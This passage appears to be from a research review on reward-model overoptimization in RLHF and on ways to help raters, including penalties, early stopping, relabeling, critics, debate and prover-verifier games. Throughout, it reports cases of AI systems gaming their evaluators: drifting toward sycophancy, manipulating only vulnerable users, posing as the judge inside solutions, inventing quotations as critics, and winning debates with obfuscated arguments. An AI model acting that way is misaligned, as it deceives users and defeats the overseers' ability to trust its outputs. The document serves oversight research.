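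The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N with a different model. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. The gap therefore predicted the direction of the drift, though the experiment didn't test whether it predicts the size. Some of the gap may come from style. The instruction to agree may have produced more confident or encouraging responses, and the researchers didn't control for length.

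To block the drift, they look for the policy closest to the fully trained one that agrees with users no more often than the base policy does. It turns out to be the policy that ordinary training would produce after subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing response to a mistaken user, where

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of base outputs with and without the flaw. The penalty multiplies the flawed outputs' weights by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which brings their average down to $m_0$, so the flaw stays as common as it is among base outputs.

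For dense answers, the weights are $e^{0.76\beta}$ and $e^{0.61\beta}$, so $\lambda$ is 0.15 at every $\beta$. Subtracting this penalty gives all answers the same score, so the policy stays at 10% dense and 57% correct. The penalty prevents the harm, but improving the policy requires a reward model that can also detect correctness.

In other cases the right penalty depends on the optimization pressure. In the earlier example where a few flawed outputs outscored every sound one, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 5$, but a penalty of 0.24 is needed at $\beta = 10$. A developer who lengthens a run or weakens the KL penalty should therefore recalculate the right penalty for flawed outputs.

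The method also needs a program that detects the flaw during training. The policy can learn to exploit this detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing that the detector classifies as neutral. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts where the user is mistaken. They didn't train a policy with their formula, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

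Most importantly, developers can write detectors only for flaws they already know about. They can't write one for dense answers, for example, if they haven't noticed that raters overrate them. A KL limit at least restricts movement toward flaws that nobody has identified, so the two methods work best together.

### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the policy has fully exploited its evaluator and keeps the best version so far. Deciding when to stop requires information from outside the training process, because the score that training maximizes usually keeps rising. In the plain-and-dense example, the best time to stop is before the first training step, but the approval figures don't show this because they keep rising.

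*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem for a company that runs many training jobs at once. Its rule ends a job when the job's score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row. The rule caught 99% of the runs that were overoptimizing and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that ends a job when its training loss levels off caught only 38% and wrongly stopped 25%, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

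The experiment used simulated quality curves designed to rise and then fall, not a real model, and its evaluation measured true quality with only a little noise. The results support waiting for a second fall in the evaluation score before stopping, but they can't show that any real evaluation tracks quality this well. If the evaluation shares the raters' blind spots, its score will keep rising along with the reward.

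Some methods try to avoid gold labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* stopped training when its outlier detector found signs of exploitation, and the resulting models won more comparisons than ones trained with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and the detector would probably miss a shift toward dense answers.

Gold labels from a modest amount of optimization can help predict the peak. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-N the gold score follows

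$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit, so the peak lies at $d = a/2b$. They chose this form using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. They also found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a cheaper run with a small policy might indicate where to look. Errors by human raters may not follow the same curve, however.

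### Choosing among audited checkpoints

A developer who has audited several checkpoints with gold labels can choose a stopping point by comparing them. The invented results below are for 400 prompts, with the checkpoints listed in training order.

| | Correct | Raters approve | False positive rate | Wrong but approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 57% | 63% | 20% | 9% | 48 |
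| Checkpoint 1 | 61% | 67% | 22% | 9% | 52 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 69% | 74% | 27% | 8% | 61 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 70% | 80% | 45% | 14% | 56 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 63% | 86% | 70% | 26% | 37 |

The score is the percentage of correct outputs minus the percentage that are wrong but approved. Choosing by approval alone would select checkpoint 4, and choosing by correctness alone would select checkpoint 3, which leads by only one point and makes many more errors that raters miss.

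A developer can apply the following rule:

1. Before training, choose the prompts, the checkpoints and a cost $c$ for each approved error. The table uses $c = 1$. A higher value suits uses where people will act on an answer without checking it.
2. Audit the base policy and every checkpoint on the same prompts. Give each correct output 1 point, each wrong but approved output $-c$ points, and each wrong and rejected output 0 points.
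3. Stop training after the average score has fallen at two checkpoints in a row.
4. Find the best score, then choose the *earliest* checkpoint that isn't clearly below it. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 5 points if the outcome changes on about a fifth of them. Checkpoint 1 is clearly worse than checkpoint 2, so the rule selects checkpoint 2.
5. Audit the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. Picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to pick one that was lucky, just as best-of-N tends to pick outputs that the reward model overrates.

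Preferring the earliest checkpoint gives the policy less opportunity to learn errors that the gold labels also miss. The same rule works for $N$ and takes less compute, because a developer can draw 64 outputs per prompt once and use subsets of them to test smaller values. If the base policy comes out best, as in the plain-and-dense example, no amount of optimization against that evaluator is worthwhile until the developer improves it.

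## Collecting new labels on the policy's outputs

The usual way to repair a reward model during training is to pause, have raters label the policy's current outputs, refit the reward model and continue. This addresses covariate shift directly, because the reward model again learns from the kind of outputs it has to score.

### Origin in imitation learning

The method comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. A program that learns to steer from an expert's laps sees only the situations a good driver gets into. Its first mistake puts it in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a program that errs in a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$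 mistakes over $T$ steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that allows a mistake at every step, compared with one in total if mistakes didn't compound.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the program on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
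4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the program and repeat from step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 images, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. The program almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Training on more of the expert's own laps didn't improve it, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

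DAgger also comes with a guarantee. If $J$ is the total cost of a policy's actions, $\hat\pi$ the best program that DAgger finds and $\pi^*$ the expert, then after enough rounds

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest rate of disagreement with the expert that any single program could achieve on the situations met during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. If $u$ stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. But the guarantee is relative to the expert, so a program that perfectly copies a bad expert also satisfies it. In a second experiment, on a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's entire internal state, an advantage that human raters don't have over the policies they judge.

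### Repeated labeling of language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were already collecting comparisons throughout training. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* traces the practice to a 2022 project at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to fix a reward model that was unreliable on high-scoring outputs because its training data contained few of them. In 2026, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported that production systems rarely stop after a single pass.

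*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of the model. After each release, it sampled recent conversations, and annotators compared alternative replies and marked faults such as needless refusals and stock phrases. Meta then fitted reward models to the updated data and trained the next version against them. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

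Besides collecting new labels, Meta filtered the pairs by their differences in length and number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning superficial preferences. It also had an independent check on its annotators, because its goal was engagement and the A/B tests measured users' behavior directly. A developer who wants correct answers can't get that check from an A/B test. For example, the GPT-4o update that flattered users also did well in A/B testing.

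*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulated four rounds of labeling with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labeled pairs of the policy's current outputs for 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from those labels. With only one round of labels, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances, although the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimization remained.

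Pooling the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the base policy was also safest, because policies that had already overoptimized were hard to fix. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

More frequent labeling can save a lot of work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several labeling schedules with a 9-billion-parameter model. One collected every choice from the base policy's outputs, one retrained everything after each 25,600 new choices, and one updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The two schedules with repeated labeling did much better than the first.

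A fourth version also chose which pairs the rater compared. It drew 16 outputs per prompt, had 100 small networks predict the rater's choice for each pair, and selected the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched what the first schedule achieved with 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that the reduction in choices needed would reach 1,000-fold at a million choices.

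In both simulations, the model that supplied the labels also judged the final policy. They can therefore reveal only prediction errors.

### Substitutes for new labels

Two methods are meant to provide the same benefit without asking raters again. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons to match the current policy. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model in place of raters. They refit the smaller reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Over three random seeds, summaries from ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. One refit raised this to 71.4% and two refits to 73.6%. On a chatbot task with the same model, two refits raised the win rate only from 21.3% to 24.5%.

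At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also start measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the base policy, and much of the improvement seems to come from this change. In runs with a single seed, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only this change reached 67.5%, and the full method with two refits reached 71.7%, so the change accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. This fits with how they flattened the weights until they were nearly equal. Weakening the penalty throughout training didn't work as well.

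Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use the policy's new outputs without labeling them. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic to the reward model and trains it to tell the old labeled outputs from the new ones. Training also changes the reward model's internal representation of the outputs until the critic can no longer tell them apart, while the reward model keeps fitting the old labels. If this works, the features that separated good from bad among the old outputs also do so among the new ones.

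The researchers tested DIAL during RLHF by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 227 prompts, some of which it should answer and some of which it should refuse. The prompts included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers readapted the reward model after each of 20 passes through the prompts. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set, but they published these results only as curves.

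Wu and Choudhury do give figures for other kinds of shift. With ten labeled examples and many unlabeled ones from the same dataset, DIAL raised the reward model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When the labeled texts were short fragments of arguments and the new ones were full student essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores only from 0.51 to 0.56. A model trained on labeled essays reached 0.86, so unlabeled texts were a poor substitute for labeled ones when the new texts were very different. They also warn that DIAL can match the wrong features and still appear to succeed.

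Neither method adds any new human judgments, so the best either can do is predict correctly what the raters would have said.

### Errors that new labels leave in place

In the plain-and-dense example, raters approve 61% of plain answers and 76% of dense ones, although only 30% of dense answers are correct. Suppose the reward model initially adds its own error and scores dense answers at 0.90. The table shows the resulting policy at $\beta = 10$ for this reward model, for one refitted to new labels from the same raters, and for one fitted to gold labels.

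| | Base policy | Old reward model | New labels, same raters | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for dense answers | – | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Score for plain answers | – | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Dense answers | 10% | 67% | 33% | 1% |
| Correct | 57% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Raters approve | 62.5% | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| Rater error rate | 11.5% | 37% | 22% | 7% |

The new labels remove the prediction error of 14 percentage points and recover 10 of the 17 points of correctness lost in training, but the raters' net error on dense answers is still 46 points. If the developer asks the same raters again, they will again approve 76% of dense answers, so the score will stay at 0.76 and the exponential formula will give the same policy.

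The policy stays the same from round to round only if the developer keeps measuring the KL penalty from the base policy. If the developer instead measures it from the latest policy each round, dense answers keep becoming more common, and new labels from the same raters agree with the scores every time.

### Expert verdicts where raters err most

To reduce the raters' own error, developers need verdicts from a more reliable source. Experts are expensive, so it matters which outputs they see.

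Ordinary raters misjudge about 220 of every 1,000 answers from the policy at $\beta = 10$. Suppose the developer can afford expert verdicts on 200 of those 1,000. If the experts check answers at random, they will correct about 44 mistakes. If they check only dense answers that the raters approved, they will correct about 129, because 64% of those answers are wrong. An audit or a matched-pair experiment can identify types of output that raters often misjudge. Asghari and colleagues' method of choosing pairs probably wouldn't, because it selects pairs for which the reward model can't predict the raters' choice, and raters' approval of dense answers is easy to predict.

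Experts also have to correct enough of the raters' labels to change the reward model's scores. To bring the score for dense answers down from 0.76 to the 0.61 of plain ones, they would have to recheck about 31% of all the approved dense answers in the reward model's data. That could be thousands of answers if the developer pools labels from several rounds. Using a sample of expert checks to adjust the remaining labels requires fewer checks. If experts uphold only 36% of the approvals they check, the developer can count each unchecked approval of a dense answer as 0.36 of an approval. This works only if the experts checked a random sample of the approved dense answers.

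### Prompts with known answers

Developers can also mix in prompts whose answers they already know. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how many of these prompts are needed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems and used the same model as the evaluator. The evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked almost as well as training on the real answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%.

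When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, or asserted that it was "the only logical conclusion". A panel of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found patterns that most of them approved.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the correct answer on a small share of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. They suggest that these answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

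The form of the reward may also help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that, without a known answer, the evaluator gives an honest correct solution a 90% probability of "Yes" and a formulaic wrong one 99%. The wrong solution then gets a reward about 0.1 higher. But if the evaluator can see the true answer and gives the wrong solution a probability of 0.01%, the reward is −9.2. One such penalty in every hundred prompts nearly cancels the gain on the other 99.

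A reward between 0 and 1 can't produce such large penalties. Suppose that a share $p$ of the prompts in the plain-and-dense example have known answers, and that the policy has the same tendency to write densely on all prompts. The average advantage of a dense answer is then

$$0.15\,(1-p) - 0.30\,p = 0.15 - 0.45\,p$$

With $p = 10\%$, the share of dense answers at $\beta = 10$ falls only from 33% to 24%, and the advantage doesn't disappear until a third of the prompts have known answers. So the experiment's 1% and 10% are not safe defaults for other kinds of reward.

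The method also depends on the policy treating both kinds of prompt alike. If all the known answers are in mathematics, a policy could learn to write plainly on mathematics problems and densely on legal questions. Williams and colleagues trained models that learned a similar distinction, manipulating only the vulnerable 2% of users. The mathematics problems were also easy enough for the model to solve honestly, so known answers may help less on tasks where the model rarely succeeds.

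### When to relabel, whom to ask and when to stop

A developer can make these decisions in the following order:

1. **Decide how often to relabel.** At each checkpoint, have raters compare a few hundred fresh outputs. Collect a full new round when the reward model predicts their choices clearly worse than the raters predict one another's. Pool the new labels with the old ones, restart from the base policy, and keep measuring the KL penalty from there.
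2. **Decide who labels which outputs.** Ordinary raters can judge the types of output on which an audit found few errors, starting with the pairs that the reward model is least sure about. Send experts a random sample of approved outputs from the types with high false positive rates. Give them a smaller random sample of everything else too, in case the raters have a blind spot that nobody has listed. Spread prompts with known answers across the subjects in training, and keep some out of training for the next step.
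3. **Decide what will stop training.** Apply the earlier rule of stopping when the score based on gold labels falls at two checkpoints in a row. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, stopping on the basis of validation accuracy would also have avoided the collapse. Stop earlier if new labels from ordinary raters hardly change the reward model's scores while experts keep overturning many of the raters' approvals. More labels from those raters won't help, so training should wait until the developer has more expert verdicts, more known answers or a way to help the raters judge better.

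## Helping raters judge what they cannot judge alone

New labels from the same raters repeat the same mistakes, and experts and known answers are scarce. The remaining option is to make ordinary raters more accurate, and most proposals for this use AI. A model can write critiques of an output, two models can debate it, or a procedure can split it into parts that are easier to check. Developers can also train the policy to write answers that a weaker checker can verify.

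### How much help is enough

In the plain-and-dense example, raters approve 76% of dense answers and 61% of plain ones. Correct dense answers contribute 27 points of the 76, and wrong ones contribute 49. Suppose that assistance changes only $F$, the share of wrong dense answers that raters approve. Dense answers then earn less than plain ones when

$$0.27 + 0.70\,F < 0.61, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F < 0.486$$

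Raters currently approve 70% of wrong dense answers and would have to bring this below about 49%.

| Wrong dense answers approved | 70% | 60% | 49% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dense answers approved | 76% | 69% | 61% | 48% |
| Dense share at $\beta = 10$ | 33% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Dense share at $\beta = 30$ | 91% | 55% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Correct at $\beta = 30$ | 33% | 43% | 57% | 60% |

Assistance below the threshold slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. At 60%, dense answers still make up more than half of the outputs under strong optimization pressure.

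False alarms make the target harder to reach. If an assistant's objections also lowered approval of correct plain answers from 95% to 85%, raters would approve only 55% of plain answers overall. To reach the target, they would then have to approve fewer than 40% of wrong dense answers.

These rates have to hold for a policy trained against the *assisted* raters. Testing an assistant on ordinary outputs repeats the original measurement problem, because training hasn't yet pushed the policy toward errors that the assistant misses.

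### Evidence and critiques

The simplest aid finds evidence for the rater, which saves time and can supply information the rater lacks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for paid raters working alone. But the raters did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

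The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these hard sentences. Search results and quotations raised the raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but made them less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that raters given a persuasive explanation may defer to the assistant.

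After raters had more practice, the quoted evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and unassisted raters reached 82.7% on the full set. Showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. All the sentences came from ordinary Gemini responses, so the study doesn't test how assisted raters would handle a policy that had learned to select misleading quotations.

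*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a clearer time saving. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers have to check that the paperwork meets several requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster, and made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. These cases weren't optimized against the reviewers either.

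A critique goes further than evidence because it makes the case that something is wrong. It can point a busy rater to the relevant line and explain an error the rater lacks the expertise to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. According to Jain and colleagues, one of those critics, OpenAI's CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

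Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges instead of people. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 points and left its false negative rate about the same. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

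In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognizing correct solutions, so its critiques could add little. The judges also checked the solutions much less once they had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. With only five pairings, we can't tell which factor mattered more.

Cutting approval of wrong dense answers by 10 points, from 70% to 60%, would bring it about halfway to the threshold. The tasks differ too much for this to be a forecast, but it shows that a statistically clear improvement may still be too small to reverse the policy's incentive. The solutions in this experiment also came from models that hadn't trained against the judge.

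### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposing positions and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, reasoning that a judge who can't find a flaw may still recognize it when an opponent points it out. Debate therefore mainly addresses limited expertise, though it can also supply missing information if the debaters quote material the judge hasn't seen.

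*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Its 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, a single copy argued for an assigned statement and participants could question it.

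Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Part of the gain from debate may not reflect better judgment, because people who forgot their first answer and guessed would also have improved, from 41% to 50%. With roughly 90 people in the debate condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over consultancy is within the margin of error. The evidence is stronger when participants from a group-discussion experiment, who read the same kind of debate, are included, which brings accuracy after the debate to 61.3%.

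Confident participants were right more often. Among those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were correct, so a developer could discard the less confident verdicts. But discarding them might not work after training, because RLHF made readers fully confident in more wrong answers in the human study by Wen and colleagues.

Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters against the participants. The available results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also come from debaters that weren't trained this way. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, in which raters saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These raters did no better than unassisted raters and clearly worse than those who saw only the evidence.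 Some may have ignored the arguments.

Earlier experiments had equally mixed results. Carro and colleagues recount that experiments published in 2022 found no benefit from short debates about reading passages. A 2023 study found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that the debaters helped more by retrieving information than by exposing bad reasoning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on this kind of hidden-passage task with an AI judge, which became more accurate as the debaters improved.

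AI judges aren't a safe substitute for people. When Carro and colleagues showed debates to AI models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

### Training against a judge with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test a developer needs, because the policy trained against the assisted evaluator. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The policy, a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker, frozen model judged whether its final answers were correct. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

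When the policy trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solution didn't get. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

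In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. Letting the policy reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

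Another experiment suggests that a critic can recognize wrong solutions and still have trouble persuading a judge. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic to recognize wrong solutions, and it became accurate. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a similar setup in 2026 using best-of-N instead of training. On a small set of programming problems, choosing the solutions a weak judge rated highest raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimizing the critic too made no detectable difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that wasn't trained alongside the policy helped little or not at all.

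The difference may arise because training can teach a policy a trick that works on every problem, such as posing as the judge, whereas best-of-N only picks among existing solutions to one problem at a time. A fixed critic can't adapt to such a trick. This explanation is tentative because the two teams also used different models and few of Arcadia's comparisons had much statistical power.

A critic's objections are also easier to settle in mathematics, because anyone can check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to reject on subjective tasks. People may also be fooled by different tricks than the judge in their study was.

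### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A rater with three minutes can't check a 1,000-step argument but may be able to check one step. Suppose a policy and a critic disagree about the argument's conclusion. Each states what should be true after step 500. If their answers match, the disagreement must arise in a later step; otherwise, it arises in the first 500. Halving the range this way about ten times leaves a single disputed step for the rater to judge.

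This mainly saves time, and it also reduces the expertise needed if a single step is simpler than the whole. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has a similar aim and uses models that cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can check. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge critiques, or critiques of critiques, instead of the original answer. It suggests that this helps because people find it easier to compare two arguments than to assess one alone.

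Isolating a step works only if the critic knows where the error is. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes human experiments from 2020 in which dishonest debaters won with ambiguous language or with *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaws are very hard to find. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong. A rater who checks ten steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding the one bad step.

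Researchers have proposed remedies for both tricks. *Cross-examination* lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which can't adjust its definitions to suit what the opponent said later. A newer protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, is meant to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. UK AISI lists testing this protocol with people as an open problem.

Many tasks also don't divide into steps that anyone can check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task will still require judgment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

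Combining the answers is another problem. In a deductive argument, the conclusion follows if every step is right, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that share assumptions. They suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly.

### Answers written to be checked

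Developers can also reward the policy for writing answers that a weaker model can verify. The usual method is a *prover-verifier game*. A prover writes some honest solutions and some that are deliberately wrong but convincing, and the weaker model, called the verifier, learns from known answers to tell them apart. The prover then trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a style of solution that lets the verifier accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one.

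In the plain-and-dense example, this would teach the policy to write plainly. It addresses raters' limited time and expertise, because the policy does the work of making an answer clear.

The method can make answers less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues in which the prover solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. A solver learns to solve the problems, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the final answer. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translated answers were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3% right.

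A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps its mistakes, so the benefit depends on whether the checker can now see them. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people can. In the 2024 study, people with limited time became better at judging the honest prover's solutions as training went on, but worse at judging the deliberately misleading ones. The prover had trained against an AI verifier, so the study doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the people who will check it. The training also requires known answers, which limits it to tasks like mathematics unless the clear style carries over to other tasks.

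### A debate that tolerates wrong human answers

All these methods still rely on people to answer some questions correctly. Hilton and Irving (2025) propose a form of debate that can reach the right result even when some of the human answers are wrong and nobody knows which.

One model, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Their arguments lead to questions for people to answer. The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some stated distribution, and it adds three rules:

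1. Bob chooses which kinds of question to mark, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that distribution.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual and put questions to people when they need an answer.
3. When a marked question comes up, Bob may replace the human answer with any other.

Bob could have marked the same questions that people actually get wrong, so an argument that survives his best choice also survives people's real mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument that survives Bob's best choice.

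Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and Alice's argument depends on a kind of question that makes up 0.5% of the distribution. Bob marks those questions, reverses the answers and wins. If Alice instead has three separate arguments for the same conclusion, each depending on a different 0.5%, Bob can defeat only two.

The rule would also protect against errors like those on dense answers. Suppose the questions resembled the base policy's answers in the plain-and-dense example, with $\varepsilon$ set to the raters' error rate of 11.5%. Dense answers make up 10% of that distribution, so Bob could overrule every verdict on them, and Alice would have to win with plain answers.

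The first rule is hard to carry out because a list of all the marked questions would be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff receives one question at a time, outputs whether to mark it, and is then reset. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether it marks too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and Hilton and Irving don't know how to let it make those choices gradually as the debate unfolds.

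The guarantee also weakens for real models. With limited computing power, Bob can mark only sets of questions that have a short enough description, and the set of questions people actually get wrong may not have one. A developer also needs a distribution of questions on which people are rarely wrong, and the questions that trained debaters ask may not provide one.

Wei Dai's doubt about a small $\varepsilon$ also applies here, because Bob can defeat a true statement if all the relevant human answers are within the fraction he is allowed to mark. The protocol is still theoretical and has not been tested experimentally.

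### Whether the assistant shares the policy's blind spots

There are good reasons to expect assistance to help raters. They only need to pass a threshold, and Kenton and colleagues showed that a critic can keep a weak judge useful for much longer under real training. Critics also improve as models do. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable models did better on the overseeing side of a debate but about the same on the side trying to mislead it. However, Elasky and colleagues report that every oversight method in that study succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

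The main reason for doubt is that the assistant may miss the same errors as the policy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic and the policy were the same model, so the critic was as capable as the policy. But if the policy can't detect that a claim is false, the critic probably can't either. An adversarial reward can make a critic search harder for errors, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

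Using a different model may not help much, because AI judges often share mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

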